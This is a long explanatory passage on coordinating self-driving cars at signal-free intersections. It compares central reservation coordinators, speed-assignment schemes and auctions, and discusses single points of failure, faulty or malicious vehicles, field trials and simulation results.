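# Single points of failure and malicious vehicles in the coordination of self-driving cars at intersections

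## How cars can be coordinated at an intersection, and how coordination can fail

Intersection coordination means deciding which vehicles may cross a junction, along which paths and when, so that all of them get through without colliding. Today this relies on traffic lights, stop signs and right-of-way rules, and on human drivers watching for other traffic. Self-driving cars that exchange radio messages could each receive or compute a crossing time, which would make traffic lights unnecessary. Researchers have proposed many such signal-free schemes, which differ mainly in who makes the decisions and therefore in what happens when the decision-maker breaks down or a car cheats.

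Cars are usually coordinated at intersections to reduce crashes and lost time. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (Zhong, Nejad and Lee, 2020), a survey of signal-free designs, cites US data from 2005 to 2007 in which 36% of crashes were related to intersections, most often because a driver had not looked properly. Cars also lose time waiting at red lights when there is no cross traffic.

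### The junction as a shared space

An ordinary four-way junction has twelve movements, since traffic from each arm can go left, right or straight on. A conflict point is a place where the paths of two movements cross and two cars could collide. Zhong and colleagues count 16 at such a junction. Because cars have length and take time to pass, designers often work with areas instead of points. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (Farina, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) defines a conflict zone as a piece of road inside the intersection that only one vehicle may occupy at a time.

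Coordination then means scheduling when each car uses each zone. A car 5 metres long that crosses a 4-metre zone at 10 metres per second occupies it for 0.9 seconds, from when its front enters until its rear leaves. Another car may use the zone only before or after that interval, with some margin for error. Cars whose paths share no zone can cross at the same time.

Designers must choose how finely to divide an intersection. The simplest schemes treat it as one zone and let in one car at a time. Others divide it into a grid of tiles, control only the points where paths conflict, or plan all the cars' movements jointly without fixed paths. Finer division lets more cars through at once but takes more computation. Zhong and colleagues describe an optimising controller that needed up to five minutes to plan for four vehicles, far too slow for real traffic, although its designers later simplified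 it to run in real time.

*Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) takes two requirements for a good scheme from the branch of computer science that studies processes competing for a shared resource. Safety means that no two cars ever collide, and liveness means that every car eventually gets across. Both have variants: safety may allow collisions with no more than a stated probability, and liveness may require every car to cross within a stated time. A scheme can be safe and live and still be slow, so designers measure delay separately, as the average, longest or total wait.

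Safety and speed conflict. A scheme that never lets a car cross is safe but useless, while one that shortens the gaps between cars can get them through faster but with less margin for error. *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (Klimke, Mertens and colleagues, 2024) simulated 480 starting situations at a T-junction and measured how long each conflict zone stood empty between one car and the next, counting a gap of under one second as critical. When all the cars were automated but followed the ordinary priority rules, 3.8% of situations contained a critical gap. The figure was 7.3% under a planner trained by trial and error, and 35.1% under a planner that searched for the most efficient crossing order. The second planner saved the most time, but it treated a gap of zero as safe enough. The paper presents these figures only as trends, though their direction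 is what one would expect.

### Who decides

Mariani and colleagues sort coordination schemes by how much of the decision they leave to the cars. This is independent of how well a car drives itself, so even a fully self-driving car may have no control over when it crosses.

In a centralised scheme, one coordinator, such as a traffic light, directs all the cars. The computerised version, which research papers usually call an intersection manager, collects each approaching car's position, speed and destination and sends back instructions or limits, often as a reservation (permission to occupy given parts of the junction at given times).

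In a negotiation scheme, cars make their own offers within fixed rules, typically through an auction. Each car bids for the space and time it needs, and the highest bidder among conflicting cars goes first. A car that is always outbid may wait indefinitely, so auctions can fail to ensure liveness even when they maintain safety.

Agreement schemes go further and let the cars settle the rules, and even their goals, as well as the outcome. Mariani and colleagues sketch an example that is still only a concept. A car in a hurry to go south could argue that a westbound car could turn right instead, since that would also take the westbound car to its destination, and the westbound car could accept.

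Emergent schemes have no protocol. Each car watches the others and acts in its own interest. Drivers already cross this way at crowded junctions without signals in many African and Asian cities. Mariani and colleagues doubt that anyone could deploy self-driving cars to cross like this, because crashes at those junctions are frequent and crossing times are unpredictable.

From here on, "decentralised" covers both agreement schemes, in which the cars decide together, and emergent schemes, in which each car decides for itself. Zhong and colleagues instead use the word only for systems with several hubs, such as convoys whose lead cars each communicate with the coordinator on behalf of the cars behind. They call a system without hubs "distributed".

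Nearly all of these schemes depend on radio. Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messages pass between cars, vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) messages pass between a car and roadside equipment, and V2X covers both, along with links to anything else, such as a pedestrian's phone. The choice between V2V and V2I affects the load on the network, since twenty cars have 20 links to a coordinator but 190 among themselves, though one broadcast can serve many links. In *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)*, Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues measured the delay between a car's status message and the matching instruction from a roadside computer on a public road in Braunschweig, Germany. The median was 49 milliseconds and the maximum was 69. A car at 50 km/h travels about 0.7 metres in 49 milliseconds, so a planner can allow for the delay as long as it stays that short.

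Mariani and colleagues point out that "centralised" describes who decides, not where the computers are. A scheme is centralised if one decision process binds every car, even if the data come from a dozen cameras and the reasoning runs on many machines in the cloud. A junction with no computer at the roadside can therefore still be centralised.

Some designs without roadside equipment still rely on a central coordinator, because the cars use V2V to elect one car to coordinate the others for a while. Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues, in *A Survey on Intersection Management of Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a version in which the first car to gather everyone's data becomes the leader and schedules the rest, and they consider this very close to a centralised approach. Auctions can also be centralised, since in the usual design an intersection manager collects the bids and names the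 winners, and the auction stops if the manager does. Asking whose wrong answer all the other cars would act on is therefore a better test of whether a design is centralised than checking for roadside equipment.

### Silent, wrong and lying parts

Any part of such a system can fail: a car, a coordinator, a sensor, a radio link. It matters a good deal how.

A part goes silent when it stops sending anything. Farina and colleagues saw this happen in an experiment with four one-tenth-scale model cars circling a figure-eight track under a central controller. When one car's battery ran flat, all four cars stopped. Their algorithm also allows the cars to fall back on ordinary right-of-way rules, but for the experiment they chose the simpler response of stopping every car, which preserved safety but not liveness.

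A part gives wrong answers when it keeps working but its output is accidentally false. Khayatian and colleagues list several ways this can happen. The coordinator's mathematical model of a car may not match the real car, wind or a bump may push the car off its planned speed, or a reply may reach the car after it has already moved on. Small errors matter at road speeds. If two clocks differ by a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 1.4 metres from its expected position.

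A part of the system is malicious if someone has deliberately made it send false information. It may be a real car or a device posing as one, and a single attacker may pose as many cars at once, in what is known as a Sybil attack. Khayatian and colleagues think the danger is greater when cars coordinate among themselves, because the car that schedules the others may be malicious.

A spare computer is a good backup if the coordinating computer stops responding, but it is little help against wrong output if it runs the same software on the same data, because it will repeat the mistake. Comparing independent sources will often expose an accidental error, since accidents seldom corrupt two sources in the same way. An attacker, however, can keep false messages plausible and may control several of the supposedly independent sources. Khayatian and colleagues conclude that messages alone cannot reveal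 every problem, and that an intersection also needs its own sensors to check where the cars really are. If the cars have no coordinator, there are also mathematical limits on whether they can agree at all when messages go missing or some participants lie.

When the only goal is to avoid a crash, it can make sense to ignore motive. Khayatian and colleagues call a car a "rogue vehicle" if it disobeys the coordinator or sends wrong information, whether or not anyone intended it. They prove that their design leaves large enough gaps between crossings that one rogue vehicle at a time cannot cause a collision inside the intersection. These gaps make every other car wait longer. The proof does not cover two rogue vehicles at once, which a deliberate attacker might arrange.

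### The single point of failure, in numbers

A single point of failure is one component whose loss stops or endangers the whole system. Zhong and colleagues call it the main concern about centralised designs, and Khayatian and colleagues give its absence as a reason to prefer V2V. Two calculations with invented inputs give a rough idea of how much removing the coordinator helps.

A coordinator that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Spread evenly, that is less than a minute and a half a day, but it could also be a single outage lasting a full working day, during which no car would be given a time to cross.

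Without a coordinator, 20 cars could settle the order among themselves. If each car has a 0.1% chance of being faulty at any given moment, and faults are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.999^20, or about 0.98. That leaves about a 2% chance that at least one is faulty. If 20 cars were always present and any faulty car could hold up the rest, each car would be a single point of failure, and the intersection would be out of order for some 174 hours a year, about twenty times as long as with the coordinator.

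This result depends heavily on the assumption that one faulty car can stop the junction. If the design tolerates any one faulty car, so that only two or more at the same time cause a stoppage, the probability of a stoppage drops to about 0.019%, or 1.6 hours a year. The junction without a coordinator then does better than the one with it. The case for decentralised coordination therefore depends on tolerating faulty cars, not just on removing the coordinator.

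The comparison favours the coordinator in one respect, because it leaves out car faults at the centralised junction, where the same 20 cars can still fail. A coordinator with good sensors may be able to direct the other cars around a stalled one, but only if it is designed to do so.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that cars fail independently. Twenty cars that run the same software can all go wrong in the same minute. Cars may also share less obvious points of failure. In the model-car experiment of Farina and colleagues, one laptop ran both the scheduling program and the service that relayed every message, and all the cars steered by copies of one map. A scheme without a coordinator could still depend on one map or one clock signal. The calculation also doesn't cover malicious cars, since attackers do not arrive at random and may well choose rush hour.

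### What runs on public roads

As of late 2026, no signal-free scheme, in which coordination between vehicles replaces both traffic lights and priority rules, appears to be in regular service on public roads. In 2020 Khayatian and colleagues described deployment as "far from happening", and partly blamed a shortage of research on security and reliability. The field has since moved from simulation to small trials.

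The test closest to real-world coordination took place at a T-junction in Ulm-Lehr, a German suburb, where ordinary priority rules apply. Klimke and colleagues had a nearby server coordinate three automated test cars, with safety drivers aboard, in normal traffic. The server told the car on the main road to give up its right of way so that the other two could turn past each other. It sent only time windows, and each car planned its own movement and checked that it could comply safely. The team made 12 runs with one planner and 20 with another, against five under the usual rules, and the two turning cars got through markedly faster with coordination. The server coordinated only the three test cars, while human drivers received no instructions and kept their normal priority. In April 2025, Ulm University and its partners showed two cooperating automated cars to an audience in the same suburb,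 according to *Automated Vehicles Can Also Cooperate* (2025), a notice from the German science news service idw.

In a trial in Braunschweig, which Mizdrak and colleagues presented in June 2026 as a world first, a roadside computer sent two research cars complete trajectories to follow. Each car kept its own backup plan in case the link dropped, and the intersection kept its traffic lights. The researchers say real deployments of cooperative systems are still uncommon, and that most existing ones only let vehicles and roads share information or intentions.

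Tsukada and Javanmardi (2026) report that by March 2026 a driverless bus in Kashiwa-no-ha, Japan, was turning right through a busy intersection with help from sensors on the traffic signals. In October, Chiang (2026) reported in *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving* that Nissan, Subaru and Toyota were demonstrating links between cars and roads at a trade show. The standard European message format for coordinating manoeuvres was still in preparation when Farina and colleagues built their model cars, so they had to use a general-purpose messaging protocol instead.

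Trials on this scale can show that a coordinator can guide a few cars when everything works. The Braunschweig team ran its tests in favourable conditions, with no deliberate loss of communication and no extreme traffic, so the tests provide almost no evidence of what would happen at a crowded junction if the coordinator stopped communicating.

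## The case for a central coordinator

The main argument for a central coordinator is that one computer receives every request to cross. It keeps a record of the requests it has granted, checks each new one against that record and refuses any that would clash. Cars that coordinate among themselves have no shared record. Khayatian (2021), in *Safe and Robust Cooperative Algorithm for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that these cars have to keep broadcasting their plans so that newly arrived cars receive them, whereas a coordinator stores where each car will be.

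The best-known design of this kind is the reservation system of Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin. They first published it in *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004) and described it fully in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008). In their view, sending every message through the coordinator gives engineers a single channel to monitor, and allowing only a few types of message limits how far one car can control another. Cars must be able to exchange these messages but don't need information about how the coordinator decides, so a city could change its crossing rules without altering any cars.

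A central design also gives engineers one machine to protect and one log to read after a crash. A hijacked coordinator would endanger every car at once, but an ordinary car cannot give orders to the others, which it could do if the cars elected it to schedule them.

Dresner and Stone propose a coordinator that controls access to one intersection, while each car steers itself and decides when to ask for a crossing. They do not want one computer to drive all the cars because, they say, that would take massive computing power and make the system more prone to single-point failure.

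### Requests and replies

Dresner and Stone compare their protocol to booking a hotel room. The guest says when they will arrive, how much space they need and how long they will stay. The hotel then accepts or declines under a policy the guest does not need to understand.

An approaching car sends a **Request** with fifteen fields. These include the car's identity, its expected arrival time, lane and speed, and which way it will turn. Most of the others describe the car, such as its length, its width and how hard it can accelerate, brake and steer, so that the coordinator can simulate the crossing. One field marks an emergency vehicle on call, and a real system would have to stop ordinary cars from using it.

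The coordinator must reply to a car's request with a Confirm or a Reject. A Confirm contains a reservation number, the arrival time, lane and speed, how early or late the car may be, and a list of accelerations to follow inside the intersection. If these terms differ from what the car asked for, the Confirm is a counter-offer. The offer counts as accepted unless the car cancels it. The coordinator guarantees that no cross-traffic will interfere with a car that keeps to the terms.

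A car that receives a Reject message slows down and sends another request, since no car may enter without a reservation. The coordinator ignores repeated requests for half a second, or for half the time left until the proposed arrival if that is shorter. This reduces computation and favours cars close to the intersection, which can send requests more often. A Reject message can also require the car to stop at the intersection before sending another request.

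A car that can arrive earlier than planned, perhaps because a slow car ahead has sped up, sends a **Change-Request**. This is a Request plus the number of the car's existing reservation. If the coordinator refuses the change, the car keeps that reservation. A car that cannot arrive on time sends a **Cancel**, and the coordinator frees the space. After crossing, a car can send a **Done**, which lets the coordinator delete the reservation and may also report the car's delay. Done is optional because the car gains nothing by sending it. The coordinator can also broadcast an **Emergency-Stop** after a crash, which greatly reduced pile-ups in Dresner and Stone's simulations.

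### Checking a request against the grid

The coordinator handles requests on a first-come, first-served basis. It divides the intersection into an n × n grid of tiles and records which car holds each tile at each moment. When a Request arrives, the coordinator simulates the crossing in small time steps, using the size and speed the car sent. At each step, it checks whether another car already holds any of the tiles this car would cover. If none is taken at any step, it reserves the tiles for the times the car needs them and sends a Confirm.

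The coordinator simulates each crossing at most twice. It first assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can to its maximum speed. If that fails, it tries a constant speed, unless the car would arrive so slowly that it would occupy the intersection for too long. Dresner and Stone set the minimum arrival speed at 10 metres per second.

Suppose two roads cross, each with one 4-metre lane in each direction, and traffic keeps to the right. The intersection is 8 metres square, and a 2 × 2 grid divides it into four tiles. Two 4-metre-long cars will cross at the speed limit of 20 metres per second, so neither accelerates. The coordinator requires a gap of at least 0.2 seconds between cars on the same tile.

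The northbound car asks to arrive at 10.0 seconds. It will cross the south-east tile and then the north-east tile, covering each for 0.4 seconds from when its front enters until its rear leaves. Nobody else has a reservation, so the coordinator grants the request. The eastbound car, which needs the south-west and south-east tiles, then asks three times:

| Request | South-west tile | South-east tile | North-east tile | Reply |
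|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound, arriving at 10.0 s | – | 10.0–10.4 | 10.2–10.6 | Confirm |
| Eastbound, arriving at 10.1 s | 10.1–10.5 | 10.3–10.7 | – | Reject: both cars on the south-east tile |
| Eastbound, arriving at 10.3 s | 10.3–10.7 | 10.5–10.9 | – | Reject: gap of only 0.1 s |
| Eastbound, arriving at 10.5 s | 10.5–10.9 | 10.7–11.1 | – | Confirm |

The eastbound car loses 0.4 seconds but does not have to stop. A southbound car going straight would use only the two western tiles, so it could cross at the same time as the northbound car. If the whole intersection were one tile, the southbound car would have to wait.

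It is easy to show that no two grants can conflict. The coordinator handles requests one at a time and never assigns a car to a tile for a time when another car holds it, so each tile has at most one holder at a time, however many cars there are. The plans are therefore compatible, but the cars still have to follow them.

Showing that every car gets across is harder, and Dresner and Stone found two problems. The first was that cars in their early version could not accelerate inside the intersection. A car that had slowed down while waiting for a reservation therefore crossed slowly, held its tiles for longer and delayed the next car, until heavy traffic came to a standstill. They solved this by allowing cars to accelerate there.

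The other problem was that cars stuck behind the front car in a lane could reserve space that it needed. The coordinator now estimates each car's distance from the intersection by multiplying its arrival speed by the time until it arrives. After rejecting a car, it also rejects requests from cars further back in the same lane until a nearer one gets a reservation. Dresner and Stone say this makes the problem much less likely but does not rule it out.

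### Lost messages and safety buffers

If a Request or Confirm is lost in transmission, the car asks again. A lost Confirm also wastes space, because the coordinator keeps tiles free for a car that does not know it has them. A lost Cancel wastes space in the same way, and a lost Done only leaves a record out of date. To be safe, a car assumes it has no reservation until it receives a Confirm, and the coordinator assumes that every Confirm it sends is received. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, conclude that a lost or corrupted message can cause delay but not a collision.

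There seems to be one exception. When the coordinator grants a Change-Request, it releases the tiles of the old reservation. If the coordinator's Confirm is then lost, the car must, under the published rules, follow the latest Confirm it has received, which is the one for the old reservation. By then the coordinator may have given those tiles to another car. To prevent this, the coordinator could hold both sets of tiles until the car has crossed, or the car could be barred from using its old reservation until it receives a reply. Either fix would add some delay.

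Dresner and Stone combine two kinds of safety buffer to allow for cars that are slightly out of position. The first is a time buffer, which keeps each tile free for a short period before and after a car uses it. A buffer of 0.2 seconds amounts to 5 metres at 25 metres per second but only 1 metre at 5 metres per second. It extends only along the car's path, so cars in neighbouring lanes do not block each other. The second is a small fixed margin around the car, which covers sideways errors and protects slow-moving cars.

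Tiles at the edge of the intersection need a longer time buffer, because a fast car may leave just behind a slow one that has turned into the same lane. Using this longer buffer, for example one second, only at the edges still lets cars pass close to each other in the middle.

Engineers can enlarge the buffers to cover any given position error, but Dresner and Stone say no reasonable buffer can cover a burst tyre or failed brakes. With small buffers, cars approaching the intersection must also normally ignore the cars they detect inside it, because a planned near miss looks like an imminent crash.

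### Answering requests or assigning speeds

Dresner and Stone's coordinator answers proposals from cars. In other central schemes, each car reports its position and speed, and the coordinator tells it how fast to drive or when to arrive. Khayatian and colleagues say these schemes can get more cars through because cars do not have to stop and ask repeatedly, but the coordinator has more computing to do.

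Assignment schemes are sensitive to delay. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second reports its position, and the coordinator tells it to slow to 15. The coordinator's calculation assumes that the car slows immediately. If the reply takes 1.1 seconds, the car will be 5.5 metres ahead of its calculated position. Because the length of the delay is not known in advance, the coordinator has to leave extra space around the car.

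Khayatian calculates this extra buffer by multiplying the longest possible delay by the maximum speed. In his simulation, two messages could take up to 0.1 seconds each and the coordinator's computing up to 0.9, for a total of 1.1 seconds. At 22.3 metres per second (50 miles per hour), that requires a buffer of 24.5 metres, about four times the length of a simulated car. With the longest delay from the Braunschweig trial, 69 milliseconds, the buffer would be 1.5 metres at the same speed, although that roadside computer was guiding only two cars.

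Khayatian's scheme, Crossroads+, makes the delay predictable rather than shorter. The cars first synchronise their clocks with the coordinator. Each car then reports its position and speed with a timestamp, and the coordinator tells it to change speed once the longest possible delay has passed since that timestamp. The car keeps its speed until then, so the coordinator can calculate where the car will be when it changes speed and does not need the extra buffer. If no reply arrives in time, the car stops before the intersection.

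To choose the speed, the coordinator works out where the new car's path crosses that of each car already on its schedule, and when that car will get there. It adds a safety gap and calculates how fast the new car should drive to arrive after the gap. It then assigns the lowest of these speeds. The gap is

(length of the longest car + position buffer) ÷ lowest speed the coordinator assigns.

With 6-metre cars, a 2-metre buffer and a lowest speed of 5 metres per second, the gap would be 1.6 seconds.

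Khayatian proves by induction that this is safe. Halfway through the gap, the earlier car is past the crossing point by at least half the combined length of the longest car and the buffer, and the new car is at least as far short of it. The proof treats the crossing as a point, so the buffer must also be at least as long as a car is wide. Every new car is then clear of all the scheduled ones, however many there are. The proof assumes that all the cars are automated and connected, and deviate from their paths by no more than the buffer.

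Khayatian tested Crossroads+ with eight one-tenth-scale cars, running each of ten traffic scenarios ten times. Throughput was 15% higher on average than under a scheme that assigned speeds but needed the delay buffer. In simulation, Crossroads+ did 36% better than that scheme and 16% better than a scheme that answered requests and exchanged up to 14 times as many messages.

The 16% advantage may be exaggerated, since Khayatian also added the delay buffer to the request-answering scheme. In a system like Dresner and Stone's, the car proposes its own arrival time, so a late reply does not put it in an unexpected place. The number of messages also depends on how cars make requests. Dresner and Stone cut the average in moderate traffic from about 561 messages per car to 6 by changing how cars estimate their arrival times, although the labels in their table are swapped.

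Another weakness of assigning a constant speed is that a car briefly slowed by wind or a bump will arrive late even if it returns to the right speed. Khayatian tested this with a model car 0.6 metres long, using a small disturbance and errors of up to 10% in its assumed properties. The car was 0.54 metres from its expected position when it entered the intersection. His next design therefore assigns an arrival time and arrival speed and lets the car plan its own approach, so it can make up lost time. A turning car can also approach at normal speed and slow down just before the turn, instead of driving slowly all the way.

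### How much delay reservations save

Most of the evidence that reservations reduce delay comes from simulation. Dresner and Stone define delay as the extra travel time an intersection causes. Their first comparison used one lane in each direction, a speed limit of 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and cars that appeared at random and could not turn. The traffic lights ran on cycles of 10, 30 or 50 seconds.

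In the heaviest traffic, about one car per second across the intersection, cars arrived faster than any of the traffic lights could let them through. Reservations on a 2 × 2 grid added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. Even treating the whole intersection as one tile caused almost no delay until traffic reached about two-thirds of that rate, when cars began to come to a standstill.

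A fuller simulation had three lanes in each direction, turning cars and a 24 × 24 grid. Dresner and Stone compared it with an unsafe ideal in which cars passed through one another and slowed only to turn. Average delay under the reservation system reached 0.35 seconds in heavier traffic and was never more than a second above the ideal. When the coordinator imitated a stop sign, average delay was about 3 seconds above the ideal in light traffic and grew as traffic increased. Dresner and Stone describe the overall reduction in delay as "two orders of magnitude", or about a hundredfold.

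Real traffic lights could do somewhat better than the simulated ones, which ran on fixed cycles. Dresner and Stone cite SCOOT, a system that adjusts signals to current traffic and cuts delay by an average of 20% compared with pre-set timings, but that is far too little to close the gap. The simplified physics matters more, because the simulated cars never skidded. Reservations save time by letting fast cars pass close together, and larger buffers for wet roads or worn brakes would reduce those savings. When Khayatian enlarged the safety buffer by 10% to 50% in his own simulation, travel times rose only in heavier traffic, which is when reservations help most.

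Other researchers provide some support. Zhong and colleagues describe a comparison by Fajardo and colleagues in which first-come, first-served reservations clearly outperformed traffic signals at low, medium and high traffic volumes.

A central coordinator can also give some vehicles priority. Dresner and Stone made one vehicle in a thousand an emergency vehicle and simulated 100 hours at each traffic level. Whenever an emergency vehicle approached, the coordinator granted reservations only to cars in its lane, so the cars in front of it were cleared too. Emergency vehicles had shorter delays than other traffic at every level, and the difference grew as traffic increased.

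First come, first served has drawbacks. Zhong and colleagues note that a road with more lanes gets a larger share of the intersection, because more of its cars are at the front of a queue and can make reservations. A single car from a side road can also break up a group of cars travelling together on the main road. A coordinator could use a different policy, such as choosing the order that minimises total delay, but this usually takes more computing.

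### What the advocates concede

Khayatian accepts that central schemes have a single point of failure and are harder to extend than schemes without a coordinator, since every intersection needs its own equipment. He considers coordination among cars better suited to rural roads and quiet intersections that now have stop signs. Cities can still adopt central schemes gradually, equipping one busy intersection at a time.

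Dresner and Stone assume that each intersection has a radio able to communicate with hundreds of cars at once and a computer that can reply to them quickly. They considered this realistic in 2008 because one desktop computer could run their whole simulation, including every car, in real time.

In *Safe and Robust Autonomous Intersection Management Methods*, Chamideh (2021) expects greater demands if cars and roads also share sensor data. On-board computers are too limited to combine and store all of it, and distant cloud servers are too slow, so base stations or roadside computers would have to do the computing. Chamideh also says that existing systems on the 5.9 GHz band, which many countries reserve for traffic messages, lack the speed and bandwidth for many of the proposed applications.

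In Dresner and Stone's system, the computing load grows in proportion to the number of tiles in the grid, so a 24 × 24 grid takes about four times as much work as a 12 × 12 one. A finer grid can also cause more delay. With two lanes in each direction, a 3 × 3 grid did worse than a 2 × 2 grid because cars travelling in opposite directions competed for the middle row of tiles. Zhong and colleagues found no study that set a time limit for planning the crossings, so good results in simulation do not show that a coordinator could keep up with real traffic.

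Cars also have little control over the outcome. Dresner and Stone's coordinator chooses the lane in which a car leaves the intersection and how it accelerates as it crosses. It does not have to explain a rejection, and a car can respond to an unsuitable counter-offer only by cancelling it and asking again. The emergency field is the only part of a Request that indicates urgency, so a passenger rushing to catch a flight gets the same treatment as one with time to spare. Dresner and Stone suggest that future versions could let cars trade space in the intersection, so that a car could accept a long wait one day in exchange for a quick crossing on a more important day.

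## The case for auctions and negotiation

First come, first served ignores that waiting costs some passengers more than others. Suppose two cars reach an intersection together and one must wait. If the wait would cost one passenger 50 cents' worth of time and the other 10 cents' worth, letting the hurried passenger go first saves 40 cents. A coordinator cannot work this out from the cars' positions and speeds, because only the passengers know how urgent their trips are. Asking them does not help if they can answer for free, since anyone can claim to be in a hurry. Mariani and colleagues class intersection crossing as a competitive problem, in which each car tries to cross as soon as possible and has no incentive to help the others.

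An auction makes passengers pay for priority. Those with time to spare have a reason to bid low, so urgent cars go first without anyone collecting or judging passengers' reasons for hurrying. Human drivers could hardly bid at every intersection, but a self-driving car can bid for its passenger in a fraction of a second.

### Why honest bidding pays in a single round

In a second-price auction, each car submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder goes first and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose going first is worth 50¢ to a car. The table shows how much the car gains or loses for each of three possible bids.

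| Highest rival bid | Car bids 30¢ | Car bids 50¢ (honest) | Car bids 100¢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20¢ | wins, gains 30¢ | wins, gains 30¢ | wins, gains 30¢ |
| 40¢ | loses, gains nothing | wins, gains 10¢ | wins, gains 10¢ |
| 70¢ | loses, gains nothing | loses, gains nothing | wins, loses 20¢ |

Overbidding changes the result only when a rival has bid more than the crossing is worth to the car, and the car then pays more than that value. Underbidding changes the result only by making the car lose a crossing it would have won for less than its value. The car therefore does best to bid its true value, whatever the others bid.

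This argument assumes a single auction, but at a real intersection the losers bid again and new cars keep arriving. Suppose each turn of waiting costs car A 30¢, and its rivals B and C bid 40¢ and 5¢. Going last would cost A two turns, or 60¢, so its honest bid is 60¢. With that bid, A wins and pays 40¢. If A bids 20¢ instead, B goes first, and A loses 30¢ in waiting and then beats C for 5¢. Its total cost is 35¢, which is 5¢ less than if it had bid honestly. But if a fourth car bids 45¢ in the meantime, A waits two turns and its total cost rises to 65¢. A's best bid therefore depends on which cars it expects to arrive next.

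Rey, Levin and Dixit (2020), in *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions*, found the same problem in simulations of a four-lane intersection, where prices based only on the cars already present could reward bids below the true cost of delay. In their solution, each car bids once, when it reaches the front of its lane, and pays for the delay it is expected to cause other cars, including those that have not arrived yet. Honest bidding is again the best strategy, but the coordinator must know how often cars arrive and how much they usually bid, which Rey and colleagues think it could learn from observation.

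### An auction at every intersection

*Auction-based autonomous intersection management* (Carlino, Boyles and Stone, 2013) proposes a second-price auction in which cars in the same lane can pool their bids. Only the car at the front of each lane can win, because the others cannot get past it, but the cars behind can add money to its bid so that their lane moves sooner.

In one example, car B, at the front of one lane, bids 30¢, and car G behind it adds 20¢. The next-highest lane bids 40¢ in total. B wins, and the two cars split the 40¢ price in proportion to their bids, so B pays 24¢ and G pays 16¢. G must then bid again for its own crossing. At an intersection that uses reservations, the auction chooses one car per round, and cars whose paths do not cross the winner's can go at the same time. Those cars' bids do not raise the price, since the winner does not delay them.

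Passengers set a budget for the trip, and a program that Carlino and colleagues call a wallet bids for them, dividing what is left evenly among the remaining intersections. A car with $1 left and ten intersections to cross bids 10¢ at the next one. The wallet never pays for cars ahead, because the money might bring no benefit.

The traffic authority can also multiply some cars' bids through a "system bid", which favours cars that have been waiting a long time, cars leaving a full road or entering an emptier one, and cars that can cross alongside others already admitted. Without this last adjustment, two streams with similar bids would take turns, and the intersection would work as if it had stop signs.

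Carlino and colleagues simulated 30,000 trips in each of four cities, with budgets from $0 to $5. The table gives the average trip time in minutes. In the "equal bids" columns every car counts the same, so the choice depends on how many cars are trying to go.

| City | First come, first served | Equal bids | Auction | Equal bids with system bids | Auction with system bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
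| Austin | 81 | 80 | 77 | 78 | 72 |
| Baton Rouge | 27 | 29 | 30 | 21 | 21 |
| San Francisco | 31 | 31 | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| Seattle | 79 | 49 | 44 | 60 | 58 |

The auction shortened trips in three cities, but much of the gain did not come from bidding by urgency. In Seattle, the auction saved 35 minutes compared with first come, first served, and equal bids alone saved 30. System bids helped a great deal in Baton Rouge but made things worse in Seattle. Carlino and colleagues call the contribution of system bids unclear and say firmer conclusions need more trials. The simulated cities had stop signs and traffic lights as well as reservation-based intersections, so the simulations did not test signal-free crossing alone.

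### A market for reservations

*A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (Vasirani and Ossowski, 2014) adds a bid to Dresner and Stone's Request message. A car needs every tile on its path at the right moment, so it bids for the whole set in a combinatorial auction. The coordinator collects bids for a second, then spends another second searching for the compatible set of bids with the highest total. It confirms the cars in the set it finds, rejects the others and starts again. The search is partly random because finding the best set exactly could take too long, but at least 96% of the time it came within 5% of the result of a 100-second search.

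In simulations of a single intersection, high bidders had about 30% less delay than low bidders, but in heavy traffic average delay was higher than under first come, first served. If three cars could cross together and each bids 30¢, a car that conflicts with all three can beat them by bidding 100¢, making all three wait. The auction rejected up to four times as many requests as first come, first served. *Resilient Intersection Management With Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance* (2021) also argues that auctions cannot guarantee less delay overall, especially at rush hour, because bidding power is unequal.

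Vasirani and Ossowski's answer is to set prices across the whole city. Each intersection raises the minimum price on a road when more cars want to cross than it is willing to serve, and lowers it when there are fewer. If it is willing to serve 20 cars and 25 want to cross, the price goes up by a quarter. Cars then have a reason to take quieter routes. (Taken literally, the published formula could never raise a price from zero, so the simulations presumably started a little above it.)

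The test used a simplified map of Madrid with more than 11,000 cars in a 50-minute morning peak. Combined with auctions, the prices shortened average trips on 30 of 42 routes, by more than half on some of the busiest, but lengthened a few by over 20%. Cars bidding 150 to 200 cents had about half the delay of those bidding under 50. The comparison somewhat overstates the market's benefit, because the cars under first come, first served always took the shortest route, however congested it was. Ordinary route guidance might have achieved part of the same gain.

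### Auctions without an auctioneer

All these designs keep a central auctioneer, and with it the single point of failure. Two others let the cars run the auction themselves.

Molinari and Raisch (2018), in *Automation Of Road Intersections Using Consensus-based Auction Algorithms*, calculate each car's bid from its movement. The bid is

(speed + 1) ÷ (distance to the conflict point + 0.1),

so nearer and faster cars bid more. In one of their simulated scenes, three cars are 6, 11.5 and 14 metres from the same conflict point and travelling at 51, 53 and 44 km/h. With speed in km/h and distance in metres, they bid about 8.5, 4.7 and 3.2.

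Each car starts with an empty list of the crossing order. In each round, a car missing from its own list adds itself below any higher bids. The cars then exchange lists and keep the highest bid they have seen for each place. They all agree on who is first after one round, who is second after two, and so on, so 20 cars need 20 rounds. Each car then plans its own path and keeps clear of the cars above it on the list. In the three-car scene, the highest bidder kept to its preferred speed and the other two slowed down.

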